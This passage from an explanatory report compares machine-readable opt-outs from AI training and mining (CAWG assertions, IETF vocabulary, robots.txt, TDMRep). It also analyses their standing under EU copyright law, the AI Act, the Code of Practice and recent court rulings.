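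Kelley submitted the proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, as an individual, and it has no formal standing at the IETF. Cooper thinks it may become the standard in practice anyway. She points out that it has no equivalent for search, although its backers include the two companies with almost the entire web search market. They could easily have added a common way to write "search yes, training no", since the IETF group had already drafted a definition of search.

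### Matching the terms

The vocabularies correspond only roughly:

| Use | CAWG | IETF version 08 | Content Signals and RSL | TDMRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining in general | data_mining | No term | RSL only: all | tdm-reservation |
| Training generative models | ai_generative_training | train-ai | ai-train | Same flag |
| Training other models | ai_training | No term | No separate term | Same flag |
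| Input to a trained model | ai_inference | ai-use | ai-input | Same flag, if the use counts as mining |
| Search | No term | search | search | Same flag, if the use counts as mining |

Robots.txt has no column because its standard has no terms for uses. Kelley's token would give it one, equivalent to train-ai.

Even the closest match, between CAWG's ai_generative_training and the IETF's train-ai, is imperfect. The CAWG entry covers any model that could generate media, while the IETF category excludes models used only for other tasks, even if they could generate media. If a company trains a model that could produce images but uses it only to sort them, a CAWG refusal of generative training would cover that training, but an IETF refusal would not.

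The gap is wider for inference. Version 07 had nothing comparable to CAWG's ai_inference, and the new ai-use category excludes content the user provides directly. Adobe Firefly's block on marked style references therefore appears to fall outside ai-use.

CAWG's third value, "constrained", has no IETF counterpart either. A developer could translate it as "disallowed", but that would drop the invitation to ask for permission.

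Under the IETF draft, any other format that uses its model should define a mapping in both directions, which can be incomplete as long as it is clear and unambiguous. The Creator Assertions Working Group's July 2024 draft, which predates the IETF group, has no mapping, and CAWG does not appear to have published one since. CAWG's refusals of generative training would be fairly easy to translate into IETF terms. It would be harder to translate "ai-use=n" into a CAWG refusal of inference, because that refusal would also forbid uses the site never objected to.

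### The trap in "data mining"

CAWG treats data mining and training as separate uses, while EU law is widely read as including AI training in text and data mining. A photographer who knows only the EU meaning might refuse data_mining and assume that this also covers training, but a developer who follows CAWG's definitions would find no stated preference about training. Translating the signal into the IETF vocabulary would lose the refusal, because the IETF group dropped its mining category.

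The opposite choice, allowing data mining but refusing generative training, is also risky because a developer could argue that permission for data mining covers training under EU law. The specific refusal makes this argument weak. The photographer could avoid it by refusing both, but that would also forbid mining unrelated to AI.

TDMRep's supporters questioned whether the C2PA specifications fit EU law before CAWG existed in its present form. In February 2024, Giulia Marangoni of the Italian publishers' association told Adobe's Leonard Rosenthol that the specifications did not meet core requirements behind TDMRep, including the conditions of Article 4. In her message, which Le Meur (2024) quoted on the TDMRep mailing list on 1 March, she explained that TDMRep follows the Commission's view that mining covers AI training. She did not say which condition C2PA failed, but its separation of mining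 from training is an obvious candidate.

Rosenthol replied that an international standard should serve all countries, and that the US, the UK, Australia and China had focused on C2PA. He accepted that people could debate which solution fitted the directive better, but he did not argue that C2PA's did. He also said that TDMRep lacked industry support, though the work of the group behind it had helped him design the C2PA assertion. Few news publishers have since adopted either signal.

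### One photograph, three copies

Suppose a photograph's manifest disallows generative training but allows data mining. The publisher's robots.txt blocks only GPTBot, and its TDMRep flag reserves mining rights for the whole site. Two people then repost the photograph on a site that has no opt-outs of its own, one with the manifest intact and the other after stripping it.

The table compares a crawler that reads only robots.txt with one that reads every signal and applies the IETF's most-restrictive rule. The table assumes a TDMRep reservation counts as a refusal of training, as the Commission's view implies. It also applies the rule to mining, although the IETF vocabulary no longer has that category.

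| Copy | Reads only robots.txt | Reads every signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | GPTBot stays out; others may fetch it, with training and mining unknown | GPTBot stays out; others may fetch it, with training and mining disallowed |
| Repost with manifest | May fetch it; training and mining unknown | May fetch it; training disallowed, mining allowed |
| Repost without manifest | May fetch it; training and mining unknown | May fetch it; training and mining unknown |

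On the publisher's site, the manifest and the TDMRep flag agree about training but conflict about mining. The more restrictive signal applies regardless of who owns the rights, so the publisher's reservation prevails even if the photographer owns them and is happy for people to mine the picture.

The first repost reverses the mining permission, because the publisher's flag doesn't apply to another site. Training is still refused, but only because of the CAWG assertion, which a crawler that reads only robots.txt would miss.

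Reading every signal makes no difference for the second repost. A developer that treats "unknown" as permission will train on that stripped copy, even if it would have left the original alone. GPTBot may fetch either repost, since its ban covers only the publisher's site.

If the publisher added Kelley's token to its robots.txt, a crawler that supports the token would need only that file to detect that the publisher refuses training on the original. The results for both reposts would stay the same.

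## Which signals count under EU law

An opt-out can be legally valid in the EU even if no AI company has promised to look for it. Article 4(3) of the 2019 copyright directive sets the conditions for a valid rights reservation, while the AI Act and a voluntary code of practice cover how developers must find and follow reservations. The CAWG assertion has a fairly good claim to validity, but it does not yet meet the code's conditions for signals that developers must read.

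### The conditions in Article 4(3)

To exclude a work from Article 4's mining exception, the rightsholder must reserve its use expressly and "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for works published online. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* states that a developer then needs permission to mine the work. The Commission adds that it is up to the EU's Court of Justice to decide exactly what these conditions mean.

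The directive gives machine-readable means only as an example of how to opt out, but German copyright law requires them for opt-outs covering online works. A photographer lost on this point in a Hamburg court.

### Kneschke v LAION

The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the association that created the LAION-5B image dataset. In 2021, LAION had downloaded one of his pictures from a picture agency's website and used software to check whether the picture matched its written description. The agency's terms of use banned bots from accessing anything on the site.

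Hamburg's appeal court, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, dismissed the claim on 10 December 2025. According to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), LAION could rely on the general mining exception because the agency's reservation was not machine-readable. The court also applied a separate exception for scientific research, which rightsholders can't opt out of, so even a valid opt-out would not have won Kneschke the case.

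Software could read the agency's terms, which also appeared in the page's source code. But the court held that software must also be able to interpret a reservation, so that an automated process excludes the work. *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*, the law firm CMS's account of the ruling, explains that Kneschke had not shown that this was possible in the second half of 2021. The court noted that generative AI able to understand such text came out only in late 2022.

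In his analysis for Wolters Kluwer, Keller therefore doubts that a court would reach the same result on identical facts from 2025. In *AI and copyright*, the lawyer González Otero is less willing to rely on language models. She argues that they read text probabilistically, so nobody could verify whether a developer had complied.

Courts elsewhere have also differed. In 2024 an Amsterdam court required a reservation that automated systems could detect and process in practice, but in October 2025 a Danish court accepted a ban in a website's written data policy. The Hamburg ruling is not final. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* lists the case as pending at the German Federal Court of Justice.

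### Like Company v Google

The Court of Justice now has its first generative AI case. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news portals, claims that Google used its articles to train Gemini and to answer users' questions. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, recommended that they reject the questions about training as hypothetical. He found no evidence that Google had trained on the articles (Court of Justice of the EU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He still said that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works.

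Szpunar's comments on opt-outs are more generous than the Hamburg ruling. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that he accepts robots.txt and Google's own control, Google-Extended, as opt-outs. Website terms could also be enough if current crawlers reliably understand them. Szpunar considers common standards ideal but apparently doesn't require them. His acceptance of a single company's control strengthens the case for less established signals, although all of these examples are location-based.

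*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) does not bind the court, and Szpunar warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. The judges began deliberating in November, with no date set for their judgment.

Most of the opinion concerns chatbots that retrieve articles while answering a question. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Szpunar rejects Google's argument that publishers of free articles implicitly license this retrieval. In his view, a chatbot can infringe a press publisher's rights if it bypasses a technical barrier such as a paywall, or if its answer copies an article's wording so closely that readers no longer need the original. A CAWG refusal of inference would add little here, because it is a statement in a file and doesn't block access.

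### Does a CAWG refusal meet the conditions?

A CAWG "notAllowed" is an express reservation, and software can interpret it more easily than the terms in the Hamburg case because its label and value are fixed. A developer needs no language model to read it. LAION argued on appeal that software must also be able to locate a reservation automatically. That is harder with a CAWG assertion, since a scraper has to open every file, but software for reading C2PA manifests exists. The Hamburg court asked what the technology of the time could do, so a developer who chose not to use available software would have a weak defence.

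The choice of which CAWG entries to refuse matters more. LAION copied Kneschke's picture to run it through an already trained model, not to train one. CAWG would call this inference, and the court treated the comparison of picture and text as data mining. A photographer who had refused only generative training would not have refused inference or data mining. This is another reason to refuse data mining as well as training.

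Article 4(3) also requires the reservation to come from the rightsholder, but a C2PA signature usually identifies a camera or an editing program. If a photographer selects "notAllowed" in an editing program, the refusal is still the photographer's, no matter whose certificate is used to sign the file. A picture agency's refusal should count too. The Hamburg court let Kneschke rely on his agency's reservation because he had agreed to sell his pictures on the agency's terms.

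That reasoning doesn't extend to a stranger who copies a photograph without a licence and adds a refusal. The stranger's refusal probably has no legal force, but a developer would take a risk by ignoring it, because the file may not show who made the choice. Under the Hamburg ruling, the rightsholder must explain what reservation existed and what form it took, and the developer then has to prove that there was no valid one. A stranger's "allowed" gives the developer no permission, since only the rightsholder can grant it. But if it replaces the owner's refusal, the developer may find nothing that reserves the rights.

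Courts have also not settled whether a refusal in one copy of a work protects the other copies. A photographer could argue that a reservation under Article 4(3) applies to the use of the work, and so covers a copy that has lost its manifest. A developer could reply that an automated process cannot act on a reservation missing from the file it collected. The developer's argument fits the Hamburg court's reasoning better, but neither that case nor the Danish one concerned a refusal inside a media file.

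### The AI Act's copyright duty

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires every company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, the policy must provide for identifying and following Article 4(3) reservations, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, gained enforcement powers a year later.

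The duty isn't limited to a list of approved protocols, so it covers a CAWG refusal that meets Article 4(3). It is less clear how hard a company must search for such refusals. The AI Office might be reluctant to penalise a developer for missing a signal that hardly any rightsholders use.

A photographer would also struggle to find out that a developer had missed it. Szpunar points to the training data summaries that the AI Act requires, according to Cornelißen. But for scraped data, the European Commission's template requires developers to give the names of the crawlers, the collection period, a description of the content and the top 10% of domains. A publisher might find its website there, while a photographer whose picture was on someone else's site would learn at most that the developer had scraped that site.

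### Measure 1.3

Developers can use the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Measure 1.3 of the Code is more specific about opt-outs than the Act is. The measure's full text is in the Commission's survey form, which Open Future published with its answers.

Signatories promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 defines it, along with any later version that the IETF demonstrates AI developers and content providers can implement. If the IETF finishes its AI preferences work, the new robots.txt rules could become part of the commitment without separate EU approval. Kelley's shared training token does not have that status, and OpenAI describes its support for the token as voluntary.

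Any other protocol can qualify if an international or European standardisation organisation has adopted it or if it is state of the art, which includes being technically implementable, widely adopted by rightsholders, and generally agreed through a process that the EU facilitates. The measure mentions "asset-based" metadata as a possible form, so it does not exclude file-based signals in principle.

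| Condition | CAWG assertion | TDMRep |
|---|---|---|
| Formal standard | Probably not; the Decentralized Identity Foundation ratified it | No; it comes from a W3C community group |
| State of the art and implementable | Largely, but manifests often get lost | Largely, but one flag covers all mining |
| Widely adopted by rightsholders | No | No, despite some use by publishers |
| Generally agreed at EU level | Not yet | Not yet |

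Whether the CAWG assertion counts depends first on the meaning of "international standardisation organisation". The Decentralized Identity Foundation develops standards, but EU standardisation law reserves the term "international" for ISO, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union. If the Code follows that usage, ratification by the foundation is not enough. TDMRep has no better claim to formal status, but its legal basis is clearer because, according to Open Future, it is one of the few opt-outs that refer explicitly to Article 4(3).

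Wide adoption is the hardest condition for both. Rightsholders have little reason to use a signal that developers ignore, and the Code doesn't require developers to read it until many rightsholders use it. A formal standard would avoid this problem because the first route, which covers formal standards, doesn't require wide adoption.

JPEG Trust might provide an opt-out that could qualify under EU law without first becoming popular. It is a framework for trustworthy media that builds on C2PA, and it comes from the committee behind the JPEG image format, which works under ISO and IEC. But a JPEG Trust standard would help existing CAWG users only if it recognised CAWG's label and terms. Otherwise photographers would have to add one more format to their files.

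Under Measure 1.3, rightsholders remain free to reserve their rights in any other appropriate manner. A signatory could therefore keep every promise in the Code and still infringe copyright by mining a work that carries a valid CAWG refusal. The promises cover only crawlers that signatories use themselves or have others use on their behalf, but copyright law also applies to material that third parties collected independently, such as the Common Crawl archive.

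Signatories to the Code must publish information about their crawlers and the measures they use to follow opt-outs, and let rightsholders receive automatic updates. This may be useful to photographers, because a signatory that started to read the CAWG assertion would have to disclose that it does so.

### The Commission's search for agreed protocols

In December 2025 the Commission opened a survey to begin the EU-level process that Measure 1.3 requires. The survey covered seven solutions from an earlier study by the EU's intellectual property office: TDMRep, "C2PA TDM Assertions", ai.txt, Spawning's Do Not Train registry, JPEG Trust, TDM.ai and Open Rights Data Exchange. Respondents could rate each one on criteria such as maturity, resistance to stripping and suitability for large amounts of content. The Commission planned to draw up a first list from the results and discuss it at two workshops.

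Spawning had already stopped maintaining two of the seven selected solutions, and a third had the wrong name. On 22 January 2026, a day before the survey closed, C2PA (2026) publicly corrected the label "C2PA TDM Assertions". C2PA explained that its specification has no standard assertion for text and data mining and that it considers such technology out of scope, although others may extend the specification. The CAWG assertion is such an extension, so any final list would have to use CAWG's label.

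The first workshop took place on 2 June 2026. A week later CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, announced in *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026) that the Commission had published a summary report. CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* describes strong disagreement in the survey results. According to CCIA's September article for the Disruptive Competition Project, participants also disagreed at the workshop, so the Commission delayed the second one. The Commission does not appear to have published an agreed list since then.

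CEPIC wants the list to include IPTC metadata, which was not among the seven solutions. It argues that this metadata has carried rights information with pictures for more than 20 years and complements robots.txt, TDMRep and C2PA. CEPIC objects to treating it as a secondary or sector-specific standard. The long history is a good argument for the format but a weak one for the opt-out, because few news publishers have pictures with the IPTC/PLUS data mining field.

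González Otero makes a stronger case for file-based signals. She argues that robots.txt works for people who control a website, but not for creators whose works circulate through marketplaces, social networks or file-sharing services. If only website signals counted, Article 4(3) would protect large companies well but individual creators badly. Measure 1.3 concerns web crawling, so it doesn't cover some of her examples, such as pictures sent by email, but it does cover marketplaces and public social networks.

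CCIA objects to the process as well as the technology. It says the Commission excluded technology trade associations from the workshops, leaving AI developers underrepresented, and warns the Commission against imposing technical standards when it isn't a standards body. CCIA is not neutral, since it was one of the excluded associations. But Measure 1.3 calls for an inclusive process involving AI providers, so a list that few of them had helped to discuss would be hard to describe as "generally agreed".

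Its warning about "mandating" CAWG and TDMRep overstates the Code's effect. Listing them would bind only the Code's signatories, and signing is voluntary. Listing might still affect other companies in practice, because the AI Office supervises every provider under Article 53 and could reasonably expect non-signatories to know about opt-outs on an official list.

### A registry based on fingerprints

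The Commission has also considered how to handle copies that carry no opt-out. It published a year-long feasibility study, described by Wolters Kluwer, of a registry that would identify works by their content. The registry would use the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an ISO standard since 2024. The code is a fingerprint designed to survive compression, cropping and small edits.

A photographer would compute the code for a picture, create a record in the registry and add an opt-out. A developer that had collected a copy would compute its code in the same way and check it against the registry. Large rightsholders could register works in bulk, and individuals could fill in a form. The study also describes a second check, run before downloading, that would exclude whole websites whose owners had opted out.

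This would address two weaknesses of the CAWG assertion, lost manifests and outdated choices, because the opt-out would be in a single record that the photographer could update. It would also create work for developers, who said in the study that lookups must be automated, fast and cheap enough for very large collections. The registry would also need a way to settle disputes, since computing a picture's code doesn't prove ownership.

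The design isn't entirely new, since TDM.ai, one of the seven solutions in the Commission's survey, also uses ISCC codes. Open Future considers TDM.ai conceptually strong but notes that it is not in active use and depends on registry infrastructure that somebody would have to provide and govern. ISCC's status as an ISO standard would not automatically satisfy Measure 1.3, because the standard covers how to identify content, not the opt-out attached to it.

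The Commission intends any registry to complement other opt-outs. It can't easily make registration compulsory, because the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, bars countries from making copyright protection depend on formalities such as registration. A photographer could therefore use the CAWG assertion and a registry together. The Commission has not yet decided whether to build one.
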